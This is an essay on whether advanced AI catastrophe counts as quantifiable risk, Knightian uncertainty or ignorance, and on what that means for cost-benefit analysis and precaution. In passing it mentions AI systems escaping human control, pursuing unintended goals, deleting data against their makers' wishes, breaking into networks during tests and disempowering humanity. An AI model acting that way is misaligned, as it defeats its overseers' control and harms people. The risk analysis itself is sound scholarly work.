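# Classifying advanced AI risk as quantifiable risk, Knightian uncertainty or ignorance

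## Risk, uncertainty and ignorance, and what depends on the difference

Economists and decision theorists usually classify situations with an open outcome as risk, uncertainty or ignorance, depending on how much the person facing them knows. Under risk, the person can list everything that may happen and give a well-founded probability for each item. Under uncertainty, the person can list the outcomes but lacks such probabilities. Under ignorance, the list itself has gaps. Everyday speech calls all three "risk", and the term "AI risk" uses the word in this broad sense. It covers anything from a chatbot's wrong answer to the extinction of humanity, and people who use it need not believe that anyone could put a probability on the harm.

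The distinction between risk, uncertainty and ignorance matters for advanced AI because governments' existing rules for dealing with possible catastrophes require different inputs. Cost-benefit analysis, in which an agency adds up gains and losses weighted by their likelihood, needs probabilities. Other rules can work with a range of probabilities. Several versions of the precautionary principle, which tells regulators to guard against grave threats before they are proven, are meant for cases in which nobody can supply a probability. Which rule applies to a possible AI catastrophe therefore depends on whether it is a case of risk, uncertainty or ignorance.

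### Knight and Keynes

*Risk, uncertainty and prophet* (Rakow, 2023) notes that the distinction is commonly credited to the American economist Frank Knight. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), Knight set out to explain why profit exists. In theory, competition drives the price of a good down to its cost, yet real firms make profits and losses. Some economists had explained profit as the reward for bearing risk. Knight replied that the word "risk" sometimes means "a quantity susceptible of measurement" and sometimes means something that nobody can measure. Measurable risk cannot explain profit, because a firm can turn it into an ordinary expense. A champagne producer, for example, knows roughly what share of bottles will burst in the cellar and includes the loss in the price. Insurance turns the risk of fire into an expense in a similar way. No one can say whether a particular building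 will burn, but an insurer that covers thousands of buildings knows roughly how many will.

Knight also asked how people arrive at such numbers. For a perfect die, they can calculate that each face has one chance in six because the faces are alike, and a few hundred thousand throws would add nothing. For fire, they have to sort buildings into groups as alike as possible and count how many burned. Forecasters now call such a group a reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate the frequency of a new event. Knight called the third method an estimate, used where there is "no valid basis of any kind for classifying instances". A manufacturer considering whether to enlarge his factory makes some calculations, but his decision is so unlike others that he could learn little from a table of past factory extensions. He forms a judgement, and then judges how far to trust it. Knight reserved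 the word "uncertainty" for cases like this one.

Knight qualified his distinction in the book in a way that fits poorly with the modern use of his name. Pooling makes a measurable risk harmless, but it takes many cases. When a person faces one case in isolation, Knight wrote, it makes "no difference for conduct" whether the uncertainty is measurable, since the person forms a best estimate and acts on it either way. He thought that hardly any decision is isolated in this sense, except one that stakes a whole fortune or a life. A catastrophe that ended civilisation would be a stake of that sort, so on a strict reading the distinction would not matter in the case where people now invoke it most. But Knight was describing how people behave. If a regulator's rule requires a justified probability, it matters whether the regulator has one, even for an event that cannot be repeated. Later decision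 rules of this kind, more than the economics of insurance, make the distinction important for AI.

The other classic text is John Maynard Keynes's article *The General Theory of Employment* (1937), which answers critics of his book of the previous year and explains with examples what he meant by "uncertain" knowledge. Roulette is not uncertain in his sense, life expectancy is slightly uncertain, and the weather is moderately uncertain. His examples of uncertain matters are the prospect of a European war, the price of copper and the rate of interest twenty years ahead, the obsolescence of a new invention, and the position of private wealth-owners in 1970. He wrote that "we simply do not know" about these, and that science offers no basis for calculating any probability for them.

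This passage dates from 1937, as the economist John Kay points out in *Radical Uncertainty*, an article about his book of the same name with Mervyn King. Some writers date it to 1921, the year of Knight's book and of Keynes's own *A Treatise on Probability*. The date has some bearing on the argument because, by Kay's account, Keynes had already tried the main alternative when he wrote that we do not know. That alternative was subjective probability, which his Cambridge colleague Frank Ramsey had developed in the years between. A subjective probability is a number that expresses a person's degree of belief, whether or not data or a model support it. Kay writes that Keynes accepted Ramsey's argument for a while, then returned to his earlier view after experience of policy and with new ideas about the economy.

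Keynes said that people still have to act, and that this need makes them behave as if they had made a proper calculation. They assume that the present is a good guide to the future, trust current prices to reflect future prospects, or do what the majority does. He thought these methods were flimsy and liable to collapse suddenly. The first resembles a common argument that AI will not ruin civilisation because earlier inventions did not.

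### The categories and the scale between them

A risk is quantifiable when someone can list the possible outcomes and justify probabilities for them. Car insurance is an everyday example, and a hospital program that reads X-rays can be another. If its makers have tested it on many thousands of scans from the same machines and similar patients, they know what share of fractures it misses. They can use that share as the probability that it will miss a fracture tomorrow, because tomorrow's scans will be of the same kind.

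In bounded uncertainty, the evidence limits a probability to a range but doesn't indicate where in the range it lies. Suppose doctors know only that a drug harms between one in 40,000 and one in 20,000 users. If ten million people take it, the health service should expect between 250 and 500 injuries, which is enough information to plan hospital beds. Similarly, suppose testers give a chatbot 1,000 forbidden requests. It clearly complies with 10 and clearly refuses 950, but the testers can't agree on how to grade the other 40 answers. The compliance rate for the 1,000 requests is then between 1% and 5%, and the testers have no basis for preferring any figure in that range.

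Under Knightian uncertainty, someone can list the possible outcomes but cannot justify probabilities for them. For example, an unknown singer's first song will either be a hit or not, depending on social influences that nobody can foresee. Whether an AI system far more capable than any now in use would let its operators shut it down may be another example. Researchers can run shutdown tests on existing systems, but to base a probability on the results, they would still have to show that those systems and the future one belong in the same reference class.

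Under ignorance, people cannot list even the possible outcomes, or cannot say what kind and size they would be. The first households to buy refrigerators cooled with chlorofluorocarbons could have listed a leak or an electric shock as a danger, but not damage to the ozone layer. Knight mentioned such outcomes only in passing, as events so revolutionary and unexpected that failing to foresee them hardly counts as an error of judgement. *AI under great uncertainty* (Nordström 2021) defends the point more fully for AI. It looks at narrow AI systems in public administration, which may pick up patterns that their designers never meant to guide decisions. Nordström concludes that it is hard to tell how probable the outcomes are, and also "what outcomes are possible at all". The difficulty can hardly be smaller for systems that act across a whole economy than for these systems with limited tasks.

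Quantifiable risk and Knightian uncertainty are the ends of a scale, with bounded uncertainty in between. If the probability of a harm is known to be between 1.99% and 2%, the situation is effectively one of quantifiable risk. If it is only known to be between 1% and 99%, the situation is close to pure Knightian uncertainty, in which the probability has no known bounds. The difference matters when deciding whether to pay for a safeguard. Suppose the harm would cost $1 billion and a safeguard that would prevent it costs $100 million. With the narrow range, the expected loss is about $20 million, so the safeguard is not worth its price. With the wide range, the expected loss could be anywhere from $10 million to $990 million, so the calculation does not show whether the safeguard is worth buying.

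Knight described "all gradations" too, but his depend on how closely the grouped cases resemble each other, from a well-sorted class of fire hazards to a judgement unlike any other. He doubted that either extreme occurs in pure form, since no real group is perfectly uniform and probably no judgement lacks every basis of comparison. Someone who calls a danger "Knightian" is therefore usually claiming that it lies near the uncertainty end of the scale, and it is reasonable to ask how near.

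Ignorance differs in kind from not knowing the probabilities, because it means that one or more possible outcomes are missing from the list. This can happen even when the probabilities of the listed outcomes are known very well. An engineer may know the failure rate of a self-driving car's brakes to several decimal places and have no idea how a million such cars will affect a city. One technology can therefore present a quantifiable risk, a Knightian uncertainty and a good deal of ignorance at the same time, which is a reason to classify particular AI catastrophes rather than AI as a whole.

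### Rival names

Other authors use different terms, and some use the same term for different things. Nordström notes that decisions with unknown probabilities are sometimes called decisions "under ignorance", which removes the distinction between unknown probabilities and unknown outcomes. She uses "great uncertainty" for decisions in which several things are missing at once: knowledge of the outcomes, knowledge of the options, and even agreement on what the problem consists of. She treats "fundamental", "radical" and "deep" uncertainty as related terms. Phillips-Robins (2022) uses "deep uncertainty" more narrowly in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, a set of proposals for the United States government. There it means only that no one can give numerical probabilities, which makes it the same as Knightian uncertainty.

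*Radical Uncertainty* (Kay and King, 2020) contrasts radical uncertainty with resolvable uncertainty, which Kay says can be resolved in two ways. A person unsure of the capital of Pennsylvania can look it up. A person unsure of the next card, or of the number of motor accidents next year, can use a probability distribution based on the rules of the game or a long record. Uncertainty is radical if neither method can resolve it. The term therefore covers both Knightian uncertainty and ignorance, and Kay gives examples of each. Nobody could have imagined the wheel before someone invented it. People could foresee a pandemic in general terms, and the book, which came out just as the coronavirus was spreading, told readers to expect an epidemic from a virus that did not yet exist. But Kay sees no sense in asking how probable it was that a pandemic would break out in Wuhan in December 2019.

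"Ambiguity" has two unrelated meanings. Many economists use it for unknown probabilities, following the urn experiments that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. In policy research, according to Nordström, it can mean that people frame the same issue differently. If one ministry sees an AI system as a labour-saving tool and another sees it as a security threat, they face ambiguity in this second sense even if they agree on every probability. Nordström uses the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's classification, which sorts uncertainties by what they are about. His "factual uncertainty" concerns the state of the world, and more information may remove it. His "possibilistic uncertainty" concerns what can happen at all. It is close to ignorance and may remain however much information is gathered.

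Knight's own terms can also mislead readers, because he proposed "objective probability" as another name for risk and "subjective probability" as another name for uncertainty. "Subjective probability" now has Ramsey's sense, in which a person can hold one in any of the categories, including those where no probability has any support.

### Producing a number and having reason to act on it

The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster illustrated this in 1983. One could certainly get a political scientist to state a probability that Norway will be a democracy and not a dictatorship in the year 3000, but Elster asked whether anyone would even think of acting on it. She may say 60%, mean it, and accept bets at matching odds. Her figure is then good evidence of what she believes but poor evidence about Norway, because no one has followed a set of countries for a thousand years or tested a model of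 political change over such a span. This is why the definitions above depend on whether someone can justify a probability, since almost anyone can state one.

Some economists, Milton Friedman among them, deny that Knightian uncertainty exists, because they hold that people's choices always reveal probabilities. In 1987 Stephen LeRoy and Larry Singell argued that Knight, too, took people to act as if they had subjective probabilities, and Kay complains that this rewrote history. Knight did say that a businessman expresses his confidence as a fraction, so many successes in so many trials, and feels about it as he would about any other odds. But he also called it "fatally misleading" to speak of an objective probability that such a judgement is correct. The two statements are compatible, and together they make the point Elster made sixty years later, that such a number exists but does not turn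 the uncertainty into a risk.

For AI, this means that a quoted probability does not settle the classification by itself. If a researcher puts the chance of human extinction through AI at 5%, the classification depends on what the 5% is based on. Collecting many such estimates does not help by number alone, since different guesses at the same quantity, as Kay remarks, do not add up to a probability distribution. But Norway in the year 3000 is a deliberately hopeless case, and Knight allowed for better ones. People can record how often someone's judgements in a field have been right, and so treat those judgements as a group of like cases. A forecast for the next two years from someone with a long, checked record deserves more weight than a figure for the next millennium. How much more depends on the record and on how closely the new question resembles the old ones.

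### The same disaster under different labels

Suppose an electricity company plans to let an AI system run a regional grid without human operators. The fear is a week-long blackout that would cost $10 billion and that the operators would have prevented. Keeping the operators costs $50 million a year.

If the same system has run many similar grids, and the record shows one such blackout per 1,000 years of combined operation, the company faces a quantifiable risk. The average loss is $10 million a year, which is less than the operators cost, so on financial grounds alone the company can insure itself and let them go. If the record only narrows the rate to between one blackout in 1,000 years and one in 100, the average loss is between $10 million and $100 million a year. The cost of the operators falls within that range, so the company can't tell whether keeping them would save money, and it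 may do best to pay for more testing first.

If the system is new and the grid so unlike any other that nobody can justify even a range for the probability of a blackout, the company cannot average the outcomes. It can still compare them, a possible loss of $10 billion against a certain expense of $50 million a year, and if it chose by the worst outcome, it would keep the operators. If the engineers cannot say what a self-running grid might do, and the blackout is merely the one failure they have thought of, this comparison fails too, because no one knows what the worst outcome is. For such cases Kay recommends robustness, which in engineering means modularity (building a system in sections, so that one can fail without the others) and redundancy (having more spare capacity than seems necessary). The company might hand over one district and keep a manual switch. The blackout costs the same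 in all these cases, which differ in how much the company knows about its probability and about what else could go wrong.

Officials who worry equally about AI can disagree about policy because they disagree about whether its risks can usefully be given probabilities. Phillips-Robins counts AI among the threats that could kill tens of millions of people or more, and wants federal agencies to report on such threats every year. But he rejects the precautionary principle for them as unjustified in theory and too indeterminate in practice, and recommends that agencies carry out a quantified cost-benefit analysis accompanied by a written qualitative argument. He argues that deep uncertainty is an incoherent idea in practical policymaking, because officials who have to choose are already weighing likelihoods, whether or not they admit it. Kay and King, whom he quotes as opponents, hold that describing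 pandemics, nuclear annihilation or "our subjection to robots" in terms of probabilities is misleading. An official persuaded by Phillips-Robins would ask for the best available estimate of the likelihood of an AI catastrophe and use it to judge a proposed licensing law. One persuaded by Kay and King would decline the estimate and ask whether power supplies, hospitals and government could keep working through the disaster. One who held to the precautionary principle would not accept the lack of a probability as a reason for delay, and might vote for a ban.

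## Stating the catastrophe and checking whether its outcomes can be listed

People who argue about an "AI catastrophe" often don't specify the event they fear. An electricity company, by contrast, might specify a week-long blackout costing $10 billion. Before people can classify an AI catastrophe, they have to say which harm they mean, how large it is, by what date it would happen, by what route, and under what policy. Changing any of these can change the category.

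### The harm, the date and the route

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three of the worst outcomes: human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment. Extinction means that every human has died. After an irreversible collapse, some people may still be alive, but humanity has permanently lost the capacity to keep or rebuild a civilisation with a future. In permanent disempowerment, people may be healthy and rich, but they have lost any real influence over where civilisation is going and any realistic way of regaining it. A disaster could kill a billion people without being any of these, if the survivors recovered.

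Forecasters may appear to disagree only because they have not specified the harm and the date. Suppose one puts the chance of extinction by 2040 at 2%, and another puts the chance of permanent disempowerment by 2100 at 20%. Each might accept the other's figure. The average of the two, 11%, is not the probability of any defined outcome, and Sienicki and Sienicki warn against directly combining estimates that have different endpoints or time horizons. The date matters even when the harm is the same. A constant chance of 0.1% a year comes to about 1% over ten years and about 7% over seventy-five. The date also affects which outcomes forecasters can list, because next year's AI systems will probably have a good deal in common with today's, but nobody can say the same of the systems of 2090.

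Sienicki and Sienicki describe four ways in which an AI catastrophe could start: a system may pursue goals that its makers did not intend, people may use a system to do harm, an organisation may be careless, or competitors may release systems too early because their rivals do. For any of these to end in extinction, the harm would have to spread despite attempts to stop it, grow into a catastrophe for the whole of civilisation, and then prevent survival and recovery. Sienicki and Sienicki ask for separate evidence at each step. If an AI system breaks into a computer network during a test, that is evidence about the beginning of this chain but little evidence about the end, since people live in many places under very different conditions and even an unprecedented disaster would not automatically reach them all. Disempowerment might not need a disaster, because institutions could hand over one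 decision after another until nobody could take them back.

### The baseline

People most often leave out the policy, and for AI it is the hardest part to supply. Astronomers can estimate how often an asteroid of a given size would hit the Earth if nobody tried to stop it, and that estimate does not depend on what governments decide. The benefit of a deflection mission is then the difference between the risk without it and the risk with it. Suppose the astronomers instead included the mission from the start and found a risk close to zero. A finance ministry would be wrong to cancel the mission because of that figure, which is low only because the astronomers assumed the mission would go ahead.

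AI has no such natural baseline, because without human action there would be no AI and so no risk. An analyst therefore has to choose which human actions to leave out. Companies do not separate the work that makes systems more capable from the work that makes them safe. A system that ignores its users' instructions sells badly, so developers work on reliability and control even where no law requires it. If an analyst leaves out only the safety work, which is the obvious choice, the forecast describes a world that hardly anyone expects. Climate change lies between asteroids and AI. Human beings cause it, but a company gains almost nothing from cutting its own emissions, so economists can describe a future without climate policy and compare policies with it.

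Probabilities of an AI catastrophe can still be useful for policy. Companies have a commercial motive to prevent failures that customers notice and pay for. That motive is weaker for harm to strangers, and weaker still for harm that would cost more than the company owns, since its shareholders cannot lose more than they have put in. This leaves room for policy to reduce the risk, and an analyst can assess how much by comparing two policies instead of looking for a world without any. If the probability of the catastrophe is 3% under present laws and developers' present practice, and 2% with a licensing law added, the law lowers the probability by one percentage point. Both figures already include whatever the companies would do on their own.

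This comparison requires the analyst to know what the law would change, which may be as uncertain as the danger. But it doesn't always require numerical probabilities. An engineer may have good reason to think that a working manual switch makes a disaster less likely, even if they can't justify putting the probability at either 3% or 2%.

A statement that covers all five points might read: "Before the end of 2040, an AI system acting against its operators' instructions kills at least ten million people, under the laws and the developers' practices of October 2026." This leaves out much of what people fear from AI, including terrorism and slow disempowerment, so a government would need several such statements and might well put them in different categories.

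### Why the list may have gaps

The next step is to check for ignorance by trying to list the outcomes. Safety engineers commonly describe a risk by a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies this scheme to AI. The scenario has to come first because we can't estimate a likelihood without specifying what might happen. Touzet and colleagues found that published AI scenarios tend to focus on a single field, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and usually do not cover the whole chain from the source of the danger to the final harm.

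*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody can complete the list of possible outcomes. The paper compares AI with medicines. A new drug may damage the liver, but doctors know how to recognise and test for liver damage and what it does to a patient, so what they need to find out is how often the drug causes it. With frontier AI (the most capable systems at any given time), analysts do not know all the events whose frequency they should estimate. The paper concludes that the problem "exceeds the domain of Knightian uncertainty", in which people can at least name the events.

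Carpenter and colleagues connect this with the mathematics of probability. In the standard theory, the probabilities of a complete list of mutually exclusive outcomes add up to 100%. An analyst who cannot describe some of the outcomes does not know how much of the 100% to assign to them. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that not every probability theorist accepts the standard formulation. Bruno de Finetti, for example, worked with weaker assumptions. They also point out that the harms of medicines were not countable at first. Doctors and regulators needed more than a century to agree on names for side effects, develop tests for them and set up systems for reporting them.

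*An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) similarly refers to harms that are "unknown and possibly even inconceivable". *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop, makes the milder claim that experts often dispute the structure of catastrophic scenarios as well as the numbers that go into them. Toby Shevlane and colleagues wrote in a 2023 paper on testing models for extreme risks that it is difficult to foresee all the plausible routes to disaster, and Carpenter and colleagues reply that it is impossible.

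Carpenter and colleagues are probably right that nobody can list every way AI might fail, but the same is true of aircraft and medicines. They concede that the possible failures in these older fields are also infinite in theory, though usually manageable "in practice". Their case therefore depends on AI having more numerous or more serious unlisted failures than drugs do. This is plausible for a technology with so many uses and so short a history, but they do not measure it, and it is hard to see how anyone could count harms that nobody has thought of.

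They also warn against using history to fill the gaps. The essayist Nassim Taleb uses the term "Lucretius problem" for treating the worst event on record as the worst that can happen. For example, a town might build its flood wall exactly as high as the highest flood on record. The record for AI is short and contains no catastrophe on the scale that people fear, so anyone who forecasts from it will expect none.

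### From unimagined to imagined

Carpenter and colleagues sort possible catastrophes into those that people have observed, those that people have imagined but not observed, and those that nobody has imagined. They call the last group *solus Deus scit*, "God alone knows". Catastrophes can move between these groups only towards observation. Nobody had imagined that refrigerator coolants would damage the ozone layer until two chemists predicted it in 1974, and scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985. Given unlimited time, history would reveal every catastrophe that can happen. Carpenter and colleagues want people to imagine more of them before they happen, and call this work "dark speculation".

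To show what speculation adds, they start from a formula that insurers use for the total loss from rare events:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Zₙ, where n = N(t)

Here t is a length of time, say fifty years, and N(t) is the number of catastrophes in that time. Z₁ is the loss from the first catastrophe, Z₂ is the loss from the second, and so on. X(t) is the total loss. In the simplest version, catastrophes arrive at a constant average rate, λ (lambda), and one catastrophe doesn't change the chance of another. Each loss is drawn independently from the same distribution, G, which gives the probabilities of losses of different sizes. If the average loss per catastrophe is ξ (xi), the average total loss is λ × ξ × t.

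An analyst can estimate both quantities from a long record of past catastrophes. Five catastrophes in fifty years give a rate of 0.1 a year, and if they cost $20 billion each on average, the expected loss is $2 billion a year. For a catastrophe that has never happened, the record gives a rate of zero and no estimate of the average loss. An analyst can't specify G without knowing something about what could go wrong, so this is the part of the formula that ignorance affects.

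In the procedure that Carpenter and colleagues propose, an agency, which could be a public body, a charity or an insurer, writes a detailed story of a catastrophe. The story sets out who does what, in which order, and includes at least one point at which a different action by a person or a machine would have prevented the disaster. The agency sends the story to a community of underwriters, the people in insurance who assess and price dangers. The underwriters estimate how probable the event is over a given period and how much it would cost, and they track real events in the meantime. The agency adds together the estimates for imagined and observed catastrophes, publishes the story and the result, and begins the next story.

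Suppose the underwriters give an imagined AI disaster a one in 100 chance each year and a cost of $500 billion. This adds $5 billion a year to the $2 billion from observed catastrophes, for a total of $7 billion. An analyst who does not speculate may still hear of the danger by chance. If the probability of that is 20%, the analyst's estimate averages $3 billion ($2 billion plus a fifth of $5 billion), which is $4 billion too low. Carpenter and colleagues write the shortfall as (π − 1) × λ × ξ, where π is the probability that the analyst hears of the danger and λ × ξ is the disaster's expected annual cost. Both estimates omit the unimagined catastrophes.

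Carpenter and colleagues measure the shortfall against the speculators' own estimate, which nobody can check against a catastrophe that has not happened. They allow for errors in the underwriters' loss figures, but the result depends heavily on their assumption that these errors average out to zero. If underwriters consistently overrate vivid stories, the analyst who ignored the stories may be closer to the truth. Carpenter and colleagues do consider inflated fear. They separate the writers from the underwriters so that sober underwriters can give a frightening story a very low probability. But if the underwriters are as anxious as the writers, their figures may push a government into banning or delaying a technology that a less thorough analyst would have left alone.

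Carpenter and colleagues list other limits. The formula treats catastrophes as independent, but real attacks may cluster once someone has found a new method, and a failure in one sector may spread to others. Writers may keep producing stories that resemble the ones they know. Malicious people could learn from published stories, and a hostile AI system might prefer harms that humans have not yet imagined, so some stories may have to stay secret, which conflicts with the step of publishing them. The full model has a term for losses that build up slowly, but the procedure excludes it by design and covers only sudden jumps. It would therefore miss the slow disempowerment that Sienicki and Sienicki describe, even if many people had imagined it. Carpenter and colleagues have not yet tested the procedure on AI, and they say that the best way to find out whether it is of little use is to try it.

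### The terrorism exercise

Their precedent is the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002*, the aim was to calm the insurance market and give insurers time to prepare to cover terrorism themselves. The federal government repays insurers part of what they pay out after a large attack, and charges them no premium for this. Congress meant the programme to last three years, but has extended it several times, most recently to the end of 2027.

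Insurers normally predict losses from past claims. Terrorism has produced too few claims for that, so every year since 2017 the U.S. Treasury has sent insurers a description of an invented attack and asked what it would cost them. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that each year's scenario is new. The 2024 scenario was a car bomb that scatters radioactive caesium over Atlanta on a Tuesday morning, and the text specified the street corner, wind direction and fallout area. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2024) lists projected losses for three groups of insurers, which total about $10.1 billion. Small insurers did not have to reply. The 2026 scenario was a combined physical and cyber attack on data centres in Ashburn, Virginia. In the U.S. Department of the Treasury's report of the same title (2026),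 the projected losses total about $14.6 billion, including about $12.9 billion in cyber losses.

The exercise shows that professionals can estimate the cost of a disaster that has never happened. They can do this because the harms it would cause are familiar. An insurer knows which buildings it covers in Atlanta and how many people work in them, so once it knows how far the caesium spreads in the scenario, much of the rest is arithmetic. Professionals could estimate the cost of an AI disaster in the same way if it ended in closed factories and injured workers.

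Carpenter and colleagues want their underwriters to supply a probability as well as a loss, but the precedent supports only the loss, because the Treasury does not ask insurers how probable the attack is. For certain cyberattacks, the Treasury has instead run a commercial computer model thousands of times to estimate how often losses would exceed a given size. Those estimates can be no better than the model's assumptions. Loss estimates also need care. The Treasury compared models of nuclear disasters with Chernobyl and Fukushima, found that actual casualties were far lower than modelled, and advised against treating modelled results as "rigid loss or casualty estimates".

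Writing a story about a catastrophe therefore moves it from ignorance to Knightian uncertainty, but not to quantifiable risk. The story can still be useful. In one by Carpenter and colleagues, a terrorist obtains the design of a nerve agent from an AI system and then needs a laboratory to make the agent. A government that reads the story can decide to watch laboratories more closely without first working out how probable the attack is.

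### Coarse and fine lists

A critic can object that the list is easy to complete. By 2100, AI either will or will not have caused the death of every human being. These outcomes are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility, and the analyst can list them without knowing how extinction would happen, just as a weak chess player can expect to lose to a grandmaster without foreseeing the moves. The analyst can also account for smaller harms by sorting every possible future into exactly one of four classes by the number of people AI kills: fewer than a million, a million to a billion, more than a billion but not everyone, and everyone. If the critic is right, extinction through AI is a case of Knightian uncertainty at worst, not ignorance.

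The objection is correct, but the outcomes of any situation can be listed this way. The first buyer of a refrigerator could have written "this coolant will do serious harm to the whole planet, or it will not", and the list would have been complete, but no one would say that the buyer had foreseen the damage to the ozone layer. Whether a situation counts as ignorance thus depends on how finely someone describes the outcomes. No situation counts if the description is coarse enough. With a fine enough description, every situation does, even car insurance, because no insurer can list every way in which two cars might collide. Insurers can work without such a list because they only need to know the size of the bill.

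The list of outcomes should be as detailed as the decision requires. Two outcomes need separate entries if the decision-maker would value them or respond to them differently. By this test, "everyone dies" and "someone survives" is too short a list for most purposes, because survival includes both a flourishing world and permanent disempowerment. A government considering a ban on training the largest systems may not need to list the routes to extinction, since an effective ban would block all the routes that depend on those systems, known or unknown. It would still have to list the ban's own possible consequences. A government dividing a budget between inspecting laboratories and fitting manual switches in power stations does need to list the routes, because each measure blocks only some of them.

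Carpenter and colleagues could accept most of this. They say that analysts have to group many routes together before they can estimate anything, and they offer four groups: disruption of critical infrastructure, failures of the energy system, biological dangers and military escalation. But they doubt that anyone knows how the losses within each group would be distributed. This doubt applies less to extinction, where the number of deaths is fixed at the whole population, than to a class such as "more than a million deaths", which covers disasters of very different sizes.

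On the coarse list, extinction through AI is therefore a definite event that people can discuss, forecast and compare with other outcomes, but the list does not supply its probability. Many people estimate the chance of extinction by adding up routes. If they find three routes that exclude each other, with justified probabilities of 0.5%, 0.3% and 0.2%, the total chance is at least 1%, and it may be much more depending on the routes they have missed. The existence of unlisted routes does not show that extinction is likely, unless there is separate reason to think that unknown surprises tend to be bad. Estimating the probability of extinction directly, without going through the routes, would require past cases similar enough to count.

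## Looking for a probability in past cases, models and expert forecasts

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think no available method gives a reliable probability of human extinction from AI. In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology, they identify only three ways to convince a sceptic that a probability is right. A forecaster can count how often similar things have happened, derive the probability from a model of how the event would come about, or ask people to trust a personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor accept in principle that forecasters can give a unique event a probability, and they think such forecasts may help companies. But they argue that governments, which owe citizens reasons for limiting their freedom, have no good reason to believe any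 of the current figures.

### Past cases

Car insurers can group drivers by city, age or type of car, and no reference class is the only correct one. But Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that choosing a different class might change the estimate by about 20%, which an insurer can tolerate.

The probability of a catastrophic asteroid impact is harder to estimate, because nobody has recorded an impact large enough to threaten humanity. But astronomers have recorded thousands of small ones and know how the frequency of impacts falls as the energy rises. They can extrapolate to large impacts because large asteroids follow the same physical laws as small ones. They can also use data from nuclear weapons tests and a few assumptions from physics to work out how much energy would throw up enough dust to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide.

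Past cases are harder to extrapolate from when they involve people rather than rocks. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, describes a list of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over fifty years. Attacks become rarer as the number of deaths rises, following a regular curve called a power law. If the curve continued up to the whole human population, terrorists would have about three chances in a billion of causing extinction in the next fifty years. But titotal advises against taking this number very seriously. The recorded death tolls span about three powers of ten, and the curve has to be extended over another seven. A slight downward bend would make the answer a thousand times smaller. The curve's exponent also varied between 1.5 and 3 during the fifty years, and over seven powers of ten that difference alone changes the answer by a factor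 of about 30 billion. AI has caused too few deaths for anyone to draw such a curve, and a curve drawn from today's systems might not apply to later ones.

Forecasters have tried other reference classes for AI, comparing human extinction with the extinction of animal species, the economic effects of AI with the Industrial Revolution, and an AI disaster with past accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these bears on the main unknowns, which are whether anyone will build a superintelligent system (one far more capable than people) and whether people would lose control of it. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, has pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro looked unprecedented in 2015, yet forecasters could treat it as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor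 accept that uniqueness is a matter of degree, but answer that extinction through AI is far more unusual than a Greek exit.

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), the law professor Matthew Tokson replied that parts of the event have precedents even if the whole does not. Machines already beat people at chess, Go and many standardised tests. AI systems have done things their makers did not want. For example, one that was supposed to sort data quickly deleted it all. And people have wiped out many less intelligent species.

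These precedents show that each part can happen. To get a probability from them, a forecaster also has to count the cases in which it didn't. The precedents include games that machines have mastered and systems that misbehaved, but not the tasks machines haven't mastered or the systems that behaved. Tokson comes closest to giving a rate when he says that species have been dying out at 100 to 1,000 times the historical rate since humans came to dominate the planet. If the historical rate was one species in a million each year, the average species would face a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of extinction each year, or about 0.7% to 7% over 75 years.

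That calculation is based on past cases, and its range is quite narrow. But it applies to the average species, and many species live in one small habitat, whereas people live almost everywhere. Its main assumption is that a superintelligent AI would treat people roughly as people have treated frogs and beetles. Someone who doubts that AI will escape human control has no reason to accept this, so the calculation will persuade only those who already share the assumption.

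### Multiplying the steps

With a good model, forecasters can calculate a probability without a long record of past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of Sherlock Holmes, who in one story puts the chance of catching a burglar at two-thirds. Holmes has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel, and the only thing he cannot predict is which bust contains it. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and how governments will respond to it. Some forecasters, for instance, estimate how much computing power a human-level AI would need, but they have to assume that it needs about as much as a human brain and then make further assumptions about the brain. Even a correct estimate would not show whether people could control the system.

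Touzet and colleagues point out that AI developers have no blueprint from which they could derive what a system will do, because they build it by fitting billions of variables to data. Engineers, by contrast, assemble a reactor from parts whose functions they understand, so they can work out from those parts how the whole will behave.

Tokson thinks a rougher model is good enough. He divides extinction through AI into three steps: researchers build an AI with general abilities beyond those of people, they fail to align it with human goals or safety, and humanity is displaced and dies out. A forecaster estimates the probability of each step from its precedents and multiplies the three, though Tokson does not supply the numbers. The multiplication is valid as long as each probability takes the earlier steps as given, but small uncertainties in the steps compound into a large uncertainty in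 the result.

Suppose a model has six steps, and a forecaster knows only that each has a probability between 30% and 90%. The two extremes and the midpoint give:

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 ≈ 0.07%

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 4.7%

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 53%

The highest result is about 730 times the lowest, although no single step was uncertain by more than a factor of three. A forecaster who is too pessimistic about one step is often too pessimistic about the next, so the errors tend to cancel out less than they would if they were unrelated.

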